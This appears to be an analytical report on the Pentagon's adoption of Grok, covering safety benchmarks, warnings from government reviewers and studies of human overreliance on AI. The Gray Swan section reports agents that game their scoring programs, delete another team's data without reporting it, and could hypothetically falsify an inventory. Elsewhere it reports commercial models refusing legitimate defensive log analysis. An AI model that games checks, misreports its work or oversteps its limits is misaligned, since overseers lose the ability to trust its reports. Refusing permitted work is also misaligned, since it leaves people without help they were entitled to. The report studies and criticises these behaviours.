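xAI, which by September was trading as SpaceXAI, made its strongest claims for Grok 4.7. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company promised "an entirely new safeguard stack" and its best results so far on refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. On HackerBench, its own test of risky and malicious hacking requests, the model let through only 3.3 percent of the risky requests that could serve either attack or defense. The company also said that Grok 4.7 checks its own work more carefully than earlier versions.

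### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

An outside test produced very different results for the same model. In December 2026, Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the prompt injection competition, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the firm tested each model in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

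| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In this test, an agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A military agent asked to reconcile two inventories of spare parts might similarly edit one to make the totals match, which would hide, for example, that forty engines were missing.

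The results are uncertain because there were only 25 scenarios. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, the plausible range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average near 50 percent could be off by as much as 20 points in either direction. Grok 4.7 may therefore be no worse than the weakest model with freely downloadable weights, which scored 44.1 percent, and no better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It is clearly far behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it says it pays for the public ones itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest.

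None of these models is the Pentagon's version. Grok 4.7 came out three weeks after Grok reached GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon's version may have different training, instructions and permissions. Only an agent that can take actions can cheat this way, so the result has little bearing on using Grok to shorten a memo and much more on the agents that Hegseth wants on every network.

The two Google results are the most useful evidence on the second premise. Both models come from one company with a large safety staff, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so headcount can't explain the gap. New safeguards didn't make Grok 4.7 a reliable agent either, perhaps because xAI had designed them to make the model refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses every request for bomb instructions can still falsify an inventory. The Pentagon would learn more by running this kind of test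 on its own copy of Grok than by asking how many safety staff xAI employs.

### Replies on behalf of the Pentagon

Grok for Government is separate from the chatbot on X, which addresses much of the criticism of the deployment. The Hitler posts came from instructions written for X, and the sexualized images came from a consumer feature that a logistics officer doesn't need. But unless xAI trained the government edition's weights separately, it shares any flaws in the consumer model's weights, including any backdoor and perhaps the tendency to cheat. Either way, the same company has to fix problems in both editions.

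The Pentagon can also add its own controls by writing Grok's instructions, restricting what an agent can access, filtering the output and hiring people to attack the system in tests. SplxAI's results suggest that such controls can help a lot, since even basic instructions greatly improved Grok 4's scores. The General Services Administration and the National Security Agency both reviewed Grok, so the government has people who can do this work. If it has enough of them, the size of xAI's team would matter mainly for problems in the training data and for how quickly xAI fixes flaws. This argument is much weaker if the Barrier Removal Board waives the Pentagon's tests.

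One reply is that strict guardrails can also be a security risk. Ondrejka (2026) made this case in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, using the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted an AI model to reconstruct what the intruder had done. The log was full of attack commands and malicious code, so the commercial models' safety systems blocked the work. The team then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

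Defenders on a classified network could run into the same refusals, and they couldn't quickly download another model. By this reasoning, a Grok that seldom refuses could be more useful to them, and some of what critics call weak guardrails would be an advantage.

Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from the access rules he wants. He also concedes that the guardrails address a real danger, because reconstructing an attack takes the same skill as building one. An intruder could steal a defender's password, and a malicious insider would choose a model that refuses nothing. He therefore proposes that verified defenders get full access and that the system record everything they do.

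His argument against crude refusals is good, but it doesn't justify a small safety team. Hugging Face had trouble because the models couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, and fixing that takes more testing than a blanket ban does. Ondrejka himself wants tougher testing of military planning systems, with incomplete intelligence and broken communications, because they "fail quietly" and the fault may appear only in a crisis. Somebody has to design those tests and decide who gets the unrestricted model, and if xAI doesn't have the people, the Pentagon will have to supply them.

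## What government reviewers warned and what was approved

By early 2026, staff at three US government bodies had examined Grok and raised concerns: the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for civilian agencies; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect classified systems; and the Pentagon's own AI office. In February, the Pentagon agreed to use Grok for classified work. Whether it ignored or addressed the warnings depends partly on what its approvals covered.

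### Secure servers and accurate answers

Officials who authorize a system's security check whether it protects its data and the network around it. They look at who can log in, how the data is encrypted and who patches the servers, and then sign an authorization to operate. IL5 accreditation is an approval of this kind. Test and evaluation staff assess whether the system does a particular job well and safely enough to rely on. A chatbot that gets one date in ten wrong could pass the security checks, because they cover how its answers are encrypted and logged, not whether the answers are correct.

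To check whether Grok can reliably pull delivery dates out of contracts for a supply officer, a tester would run it on contracts with known dates and count the mistakes. If it makes none in 300, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on such contracts is below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 contracts without a mistake. The tester can infer little from this result about how Grok handles intercepted messages, and somebody has to repeat the test for each of xAI's frequent new versions.

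Security checks on the server and tests of the model on ordinary contracts can both miss prompt injection and data poisoning. They don't show how the model handles hidden instructions or whether it has a backdoor. To find out, testers have to attack the system deliberately, and outsiders can't tell from an accreditation whether anyone did.

The Pentagon has tended to present security approval in public as if it proved more than it does. When GenAI.mil launched, the Department of War wrote that IL5 certification made the portal's tools "secure for operational use." It also promised that Gemini's connection to Google Search would make answers reliable, but gave no test results. When Grok was added to the portal in August, the department announced the accreditation and promised "greater precision," again without giving any measure of accuracy.

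GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* covers the agency's authorization policies for its systems and its AI safety team. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, told FedScoop in 2025 that GSA approves "model families" if they pass its evaluations, and that it would take the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 to its safety board together. Testing by family saves work, but versions can differ a lot, as xAI's own prompt injection results for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 showed.

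In 2025, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubted that any of the four commercial suppliers the Pentagon had just hired, including Anthropic, would meet the usual defense standards for critical military work. She said the department was adopting AI without the rigorous safety and effectiveness checks it had used since the 1980s. She relied on published evaluations, so she could not rule out that the Pentagon had run better tests in private.

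### What the reviewers found

Most of what is publicly known about the warnings comes from a Wall Street Journal article published on February 27, 2026. The article quotes a GSA report and some named officials, but relies heavily on unnamed people.

After Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, GSA quietly dropped its plans to offer the chatbot. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, then emailed staff that Grok had to go back on the list of approved products "ASAP per the WH," meaning the White House, as Landymore wrote in Futurism, citing Wired. By September, GSA's safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias and tried to reproduce the reported problems. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an agency official said the results showed that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. Agencies could then buy it for 42 cents.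 Because the White House was pressing for a deal in the same period, outsiders can't tell how much the tests influenced the decision.

By February 2026, a GSA team that studies AI had sent top officials a much less favorable report. It found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations." The two findings may be compatible, because the September finding assumed guidelines and the February report described Grok without protection. SplxAI's tests of Grok 4 with and without instructions had shown the same contrast. The GSA report is therefore a strong argument against running Grok with its default settings and a weaker one against a carefully configured military version.

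GSA also kept Grok off USAi, its platform for federal staff to try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns. Officials were told to add xAI's logo to the site and did so, but users still couldn't select Grok there. GSA's decision to look at Grok again was consistent with federal guidance, which, as a Public Citizen advocate pointed out in Lawfare, tells agencies to reassess risky AI systems instead of relying on earlier approvals.

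The NSA's review sounds the most serious, but it dates from November 2024. The agency compared several language models and found that Grok had security concerns that others, including Claude, didn't have. People familiar with the classified review said it deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, but they didn't describe the concerns. xAI had not yet released Grok 3, so any flaw specific to the model tested might have been gone by 2026, though a problem with the company itself, such as who could access its servers, might well have remained.

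Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, quoted the Journal's account of this review in a March letter to Hegseth without saying when the review was done. Her readers could easily assume that it was recent and covered the model the Pentagon was buying.

The Pentagon's AI office had turned Grok down during the Biden administration. People familiar with the decision cited trouble tracing Grok's training data, weak guardrails, and a failure to follow federal standards for responsible AI. They also said xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own system to find flaws).

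Matthew Johnson led the responsible-AI team in that office. According to his speaker biography for PRECISE Industry Day, a University of Pennsylvania event, the team was the department's main technical adviser on responsible AI and built its toolkit for assessing AI risks. The team questioned whether Grok met government ethics standards and sent memos about the model's safety problems up the chain of command. Johnson stepped down in mid-February. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt that safety and governance had become an afterthought.

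Johnson did not confirm that. He referred the Journal to a LinkedIn post praising his team and saying it had continually faced "impossible situations." The part the newspaper quoted did not mention Grok. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, states that his warnings had received "little to no attention." That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the Journal didn't report how his superiors responded.

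Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Journal. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil, but his published statement doesn't address the warnings. Gruenbaum said GSA had evaluated xAI rigorously and followed its established procedures.

According to *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of other outlets' reports by the aggregator Particle.news, GSA's head, Ed Forst, took his concerns to the White House. Chief of staff Susie Wiles then called xAI, which said it had a separate government platform and was working on safety fixes. If this thirdhand account is accurate, the warnings at least reached people who could act on them.

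Officials also found that Grok was good at imitating an adversary in war games, people familiar with the discussions told the Journal. The compliance that worried GSA could be an advantage in that role, because a model that readily does what it is told may play an enemy better than one that keeps refusing.

### What the senators asked

On February 9, Senator Jon Ossoff and five other senators wrote to Hegseth, mostly about Grok's antisemitic and sexual output (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They also asked whether the department had reviewed those incidents before Hegseth's speech, whether it had compared Grok comprehensively with other models, and how it would protect service members' data once Hegseth's order had opened more of that data to AI. They asked for answers by March 2.

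Warren's letter of March 15 was much more closely concerned with security. In the text released by Senator Warren's office, she made ten requests, due on March 30, including these:

- **Leaks.** Warren asked what would stop Grok from leaking sensitive or classified information. She cited the hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that had turned up in Google searches in 2025. An isolated network would prevent that kind of exposure, though not leaks between its own users.
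- **Poisoning.** She asked how the department would protect Grok from cyberattacks that could corrupt its answers, including data poisoning.
- **Targeting errors.** She asked whether Grok would go into critical operational systems and, if so, what would keep it from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions.
- **Testing.** She asked whether the department had done any test and evaluation of Grok, "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts."

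She also asked the department to summarize each concern that GSA and the NSA had raised and explain what it had done in response. An answer would help most in determining whether the Pentagon had resolved the warnings or overridden them.

No Pentagon reply to either letter has become public. On July 6, Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers." She was following up on a different letter, sent on March 23 after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so the complaint doesn't prove that Hegseth ignored her questions about Grok. But she asked again about the terms of the February agreement with xAI, after requesting a copy in March, and asked what testing the department did to compare the accuracy of different models. Her questions suggest that the Pentagon hadn't already given her this information.

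Warren set a new deadline of July 20, and no reply to that letter is public either. She also urged the suppliers, including SpaceX, to publish their contracts, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). The Pentagon may have answered her privately or in classified form, so some senators may know how it tested Grok even though the public doesn't.

### The rollout on two kinds of network

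Grok reached the classified and unclassified networks by separate routes, and the classified approval came first.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Network |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | The Pentagon misses Hegseth's date for Grok on GenAI.mil | Unclassified |
| February 23 | A defense official confirms an agreement to use Grok | Classified |
| May 1 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX | Classified |
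| August 31 | Grok goes live on GenAI.mil at IL5 | Unclassified |
| September 10 | Emil Michael says about 90 percent of the work on Anthropic's models has moved to other suppliers | Classified |

The February agreement let the military use Grok in systems for sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted an "all lawful use" standard, which keeps the company from adding its own restrictions but doesn't address the accuracy of Grok's answers. After the agreement was signed, engineers still had to install Grok on individual networks and officials had to authorize the system.

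*Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported on May 1 that the Pentagon had already deployed SpaceX's and OpenAI's tools for military scenarios, and that the new agreements would extend their use to everyday operations. *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the Pentagon said it had used Grok in the Iran war.

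The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight suppliers, including Oracle, which was missing from the count of seven that DW and other outlets reported in May. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the cloud grade for secret material, and Impact Level 7, which the department uses for more sensitive classified work. In the announcement, the Pentagon cited GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents as signs of success. These figures measure usage, and the department gave none for how often the tools are wrong.

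In December, the Department of War had planned to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, in "early 2026." Grok arrived there seven months after Hegseth's January date, so the Pentagon had cleared it for battlefield operations about six months before most staff could use it for unclassified work. Vincent (2026) notes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that classified and unclassified systems differ in their suppliers, security levels and methods of deployment. These differences help explain the gap, as does the number of users. A specialized classified tool may have a few trained users, while GenAI.mil had to be ready for three million people.

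Civilian agencies were slower to accept Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found in May that xAI had only recently begun seeking FedRAMP High, a security approval for cloud services that handle sensitive civilian government data. xAI had also lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because, one person said, the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. Of more than 400 AI uses in federal inventories that named a supplier, three involved xAI or Grok. This suggests that civilian agencies with a choice usually picked something else, though low demand doesn't show that a model is unsafe, and the inventories exclude the Pentagon.

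### How the Anthropic dispute increased the pressure

Before February, a Pentagon official who was worried about Grok could use Claude instead. Claude did better in the NSA's comparison, and Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal that he didn't consider the two models peers in performance. Claude was also the only model available on the classified networks. Michael later called it a shock to discover how much the department depended on Claude, according to Ma (2026) in Fortune.

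Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply-chain risk. According to *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026), a source said xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Google and OpenAI were still negotiating.

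For a few days in late February, Grok was the only possible replacement under contract. Rejecting it on safety grounds would have left the department without a fallback and weakened its position in talks with Anthropic. Defense officials did not think the switch would be easy, and it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. But any alternative was useful to the Pentagon, whatever reviewers thought of its quality.

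The shortage didn't last, because OpenAI reached its own agreement by February 28. The following week, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*. The dispute can therefore explain why the Pentagon hurried in February, but it is a poor excuse for anything left untested by summer, when several other suppliers were available.

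In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless," as Vincent reported. The department continued the move because it had also designated the company under a second law, and a challenge to that designation was still before an appeals court. On September 10, Michael said he expected to finish the move by the end of the month. He argued that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it doesn't show that Grok should be one of them.

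Michael also said that people using Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence software, had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude, but he didn't compare the models' accuracy. A Pentagon source told Reuters in May that many staff preferred Grok's competitors and that the department's research agency generally didn't use Grok.

### Did the checks work?

The seven-month delay on GenAI.mil is some evidence that they did. Despite Hegseth's promise and his campaign against "blockers," Grok didn't reach the portal until it had IL5 accreditation. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, which joined the portal the same day as Grok, had first gone through months of security testing. Grok may well have gone through similar testing.

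But the shared launch date also suggests that the delay had little to do with Grok's faults. ChatGPT had to wait too, and no one has reported an NSA warning about it. The cause may have been a backlog of reviews, the work of connecting new models to the portal, or the upheaval after the break with Anthropic. The delay would show that reviewers had protected the department only if there were a known flaw that they found and xAI fixed before the launch. The only hint of one is the thirdhand report that xAI was working on fixes. In any case, the delay was on the less sensitive network.

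The classified approval is harder to defend. The warnings came before it, according to the opening of a Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The Pentagon's responsible-AI team had objected, and the team's chief left about ten days before news of the agreement broke. Public Citizen concluded that the administration had pushed Grok through despite the warnings, and it blamed political favoritism toward Musk. The dispute with Anthropic explains the timing at least as well as favoritism does.

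Reviewers advise, so officials can legitimately override a warning if they decide the risk is worth taking, as Hegseth had openly said he would. The Pentagon may also have limited Grok to tasks where its known faults mattered little, such as playing the enemy in war games. A responsible decision would leave a record of which risks the department accepted, who accepted them and which safeguards it added, but the Pentagon has published no such record for Grok.

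On the public evidence, the Pentagon probably overrode its own team's warnings in February. It is less clear that it overrode the NSA, whose findings were 15 months old and might no longer have applied. The August accreditation shows that officials reviewed the security of the unclassified version, but it isn't evidence that anyone tested its answers. The department recommended that version for market research and supply chain management, and could publish its error rates on both without revealing secrets.

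## Overreliance: why people accept confident wrong answers

Even if the Pentagon published Grok's error rates, they wouldn't show how many wrong answers end up in orders and briefings, because that also depends on how many the staff catch. The third premise is about how many they catch. Experiments with chatbots support it fairly strongly, but experiments with soldiers and military decision aids support it less, because soldiers often make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

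### What counts as overreliance

Researchers measure overreliance by counting separately how often people accept a system's right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. Comparing the total number of answers accepted with the number that were right can reveal some overreliance. If Grok gets 90 of 100 questions right and staff accept 98 of its answers, they have accepted at least eight wrong ones. But if staff accept 90 answers, the totals match even though they may have accepted all ten wrong answers and only 80 right ones.

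People can accept a wrong answer for several reasons. For example, a supply officer might ask Grok for the delivery date in a contract and get June 13 instead of June 3. If the officer has stopped opening the contracts because Grok is usually right, that is complacency, a failure to monitor. If he opens the contract, sees June 3 and uses Grok's date anyway, that is automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. He might also be following an office rule to use Grok's dates, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the rule. Accepting answers unchecked isn't always overreliance, since people are justified in trusting a pocket calculator without checking it.

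The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

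### Why language models invite it

People often hesitate or hedge when they are guessing, and listeners notice, but a language model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (CIA, 2026) that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative.

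In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell when a chatbot is arguing for a wrong answer. The chatbot argued for either the right or the wrong answer to science and logic questions. When students were unsure of their own answer, it was about equally persuasive either way. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive only on questions where students already felt confident. This is a problem for anyone who uses a chatbot mainly to look up things they don't know.

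Models also tend to agree with the user. An officer who believes that a brigade is withdrawing may ask Grok for signs of a withdrawal and get a list of them. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton study of this effect, which found that a popular chatbot's default behavior affected users much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth."

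Overreliance also depends on how much work it takes to check an answer. Looking up one date in a contract takes a minute, but checking a summary for omissions means reading the whole report. Overreliance is therefore more likely with summaries than with single facts, and even more likely when the model chooses what people see. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap." If an AI highlights one building for a commander whose aircraft are low on fuel, he may never see the alternatives. The article distinguishes this from automation bias because the commander can't misjudge options he never sees.

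### A more accurate model can let through more errors

The number of errors that get past reviewers is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of answers, e the model's error rate and c the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of 1,000 answers wrong. Wary reviewers catch 80 percent of the 50 errors, so 10 get through. The office then switches to a model that gets only 3 percent wrong. Reviewers come to trust it and catch only 40 percent of the 30 errors, so 18 get through.

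The office would send out fewer errors with the better model than with the old one only if reviewers still caught more than two thirds of its mistakes. It can send out 80 percent more errors even when the supplier truthfully reports that the new version makes 40 percent fewer.

These catch rates are invented, but there is evidence that real catch rates fall as accuracy rises. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Long use may also weaken the skills that checking requires. MIT News mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who used AI got worse at detecting cancer on their own.

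Wary reviewers may also reject correct answers. If they reject 4 percent of the first model's 950 correct answers, they throw out 38 good answers to stop 40 bad ones. That tradeoff is well worth making for a target list, but not for meeting notes.

### Experiments with soldiers and decision aids

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

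Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Willingness to follow the AI was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are most at risk. However, a changed answer could be right or wrong, so these figures measure willingness to follow advice more than overreliance. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake.

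Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 earlier civilian participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, cadets gave in to wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often wrong advice succeeded, because they include many rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians when they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups.

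Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were no better at this than the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains why the cadets resisted wrong advice. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians did. The analysis adjusts for practice scores but can't adjust for every other difference between the two groups.

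Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which should worry the Pentagon more than the paper suggests. In the experiment, advisers described as well tested were as likely to be wrong as those described as half-tested. Officers are right to respond to test results, but they may respond the same way to a security accreditation, which doesn't measure accuracy.

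The largest military study also found aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a replica of an AI system used in targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that giving participants more detail closed the gap between the AI and the humans. He also warns against reading too much into a single study.

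This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. But the experiment compared trust in an AI with trust in a colleague, and people who trust the AI slightly less may still trust both too much. People in an experiment may also be more careful than they would be in a long war. Early reports from Gaza said that Israeli operators approved some of an AI system's targets in about 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

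Soldiers can even disregard an AI completely. In realistic simulations involving lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may give an AI's data no weight.

Much of what staff do with a chatbot, such as shortening a memo or summarizing a report, seems harmless compared with approving a strike. These tasks are therefore less likely to provoke the suspicion that these studies found, even if the memo later informs a decision about a strike.

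The closest experiment to that kind of desk work found a benefit. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria and asked for a briefing. Some could use a tool that searched and summarized the articles with a language model. Under time pressure, participants with the tool produced better assessments than those without it, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The sample was small, and one of the authors worked for an AI company. The experiment also didn't plant wrong answers to see who would catch them.

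### Experiments with chatbots

Studies that do plant wrong answers have mostly used civilians, and their results are much worse. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant, secretly varying its accuracy. Across all three experiments, people accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to Ars Technica figures quoted in Werd I/O's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People who trusted AI more accepted faulty reasoning more often, as did people who get less enjoyment from thinking.

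Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from a chatbot's record. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions and then got advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95 percent sure of. Some students discussed each question with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. Half learned the correct answer after each question. The table gives the share who ended up with the wrong answer on the fifth.

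| Type of advice | Told the correct answers? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students couldn't tell from the conversations whether an AI had always been right or always been wrong, and they trusted both about equally (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance). With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad adviser and trust the good one. As a result, 79 percent caught an error from the adviser with the bad record, but only 33 percent caught one from the adviser with the good record, close to the 80 and 40 percent in the worked example. A real upgrade would change an AI's record far less than from always wrong to always right, so vigilance should also drop less.

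The AI was instructed to persuade people, unlike an ordinary chatbot. The result therefore applies most directly to a model that someone has poisoned or hijacked, and probably overstates the danger from unintentional errors. In a fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers.

Feedback is what many military users lack, especially intelligence analysts, who may never learn whether a summary was right.

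Experts do better than students, but they sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing a model's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered medical questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the model's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

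When the model was wrong and the physicians saw no support for its answer in the sources, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the model's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, the finding complicates the standard advice to check the citations, because these physicians did check them and were sometimes misled. An analyst who opens the report behind one of Grok's claims could make the same mistake if the report discusses the right brigade but doesn't quite support the claim.

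### The Patriot friendly-fire cases

The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

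Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and got worse because units defaulted to the automated settings as established practice. That practice is the most useful point for judging GenAI.mil, because it shows that the crews trusted the machine partly as a result of policy. An order to use AI every day could also make reliance the default without anyone deciding that the model is reliable enough to justify it.

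Unlike a Patriot crew, which had very little time and couldn't see the aircraft, an analyst reading a chatbot's summary usually has the original document and at least a few minutes. The Patriot also did one narrow job, so engineers could work out which kinds of aircraft it confused with missiles. Grok answers open-ended questions, so its mistakes are too varied to list in a manual.

An analyst has more time than a Patriot crew, which makes a chatbot safer than a Patriot. But a wrong sentence in a briefing is easier to miss than a Patriot's error and may never trigger an investigation. An analyst who questions Grok may also get a persuasive defense of a wrong answer, a risk Patriot crews didn't face because they couldn't ask the computer to justify its output.

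### How well the remedies work

**Training** has some support from the West Point results, although it may explain only part of them. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introductory course could backfire by moving beginners from suspicion to overconfidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Air Force officer Perry (2026) proposes treating models like junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation. That is sensible, but if the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, staff will have to restart their evaluation each time.

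Motivation also helps. When Shaw and Nave gave people incentives, the share who rejected faulty answers rose from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost, though most faulty answers still went unchallenged. The Pentagon measures how much its staff use AI, which rewards them for using it rather than for catching its mistakes.

Feedback had the largest effect. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, it cut the always-wrong AI's success from 48 to 21 percent. The Pentagon could give staff feedback by mixing questions with known answers into their routine work and telling them how Grok did. This would help most on tasks Grok does badly. On tasks it does well, feedback could make staff less careful, as it did the students. In March, Defense One found little sign that the department was monitoring how AI affects its users' judgment. A former senior military official told the site that the pace of deployment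 might be the reason.

**Displayed uncertainty** means having the model indicate how sure it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this helped people spot unreliable advice and reduced overreliance, but notes that research on explanations in general has produced conflicting results. It is also easier to get people to rely on a model less than to get them to rely on it at the right times. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Different ways of presenting its advice changed how often they followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

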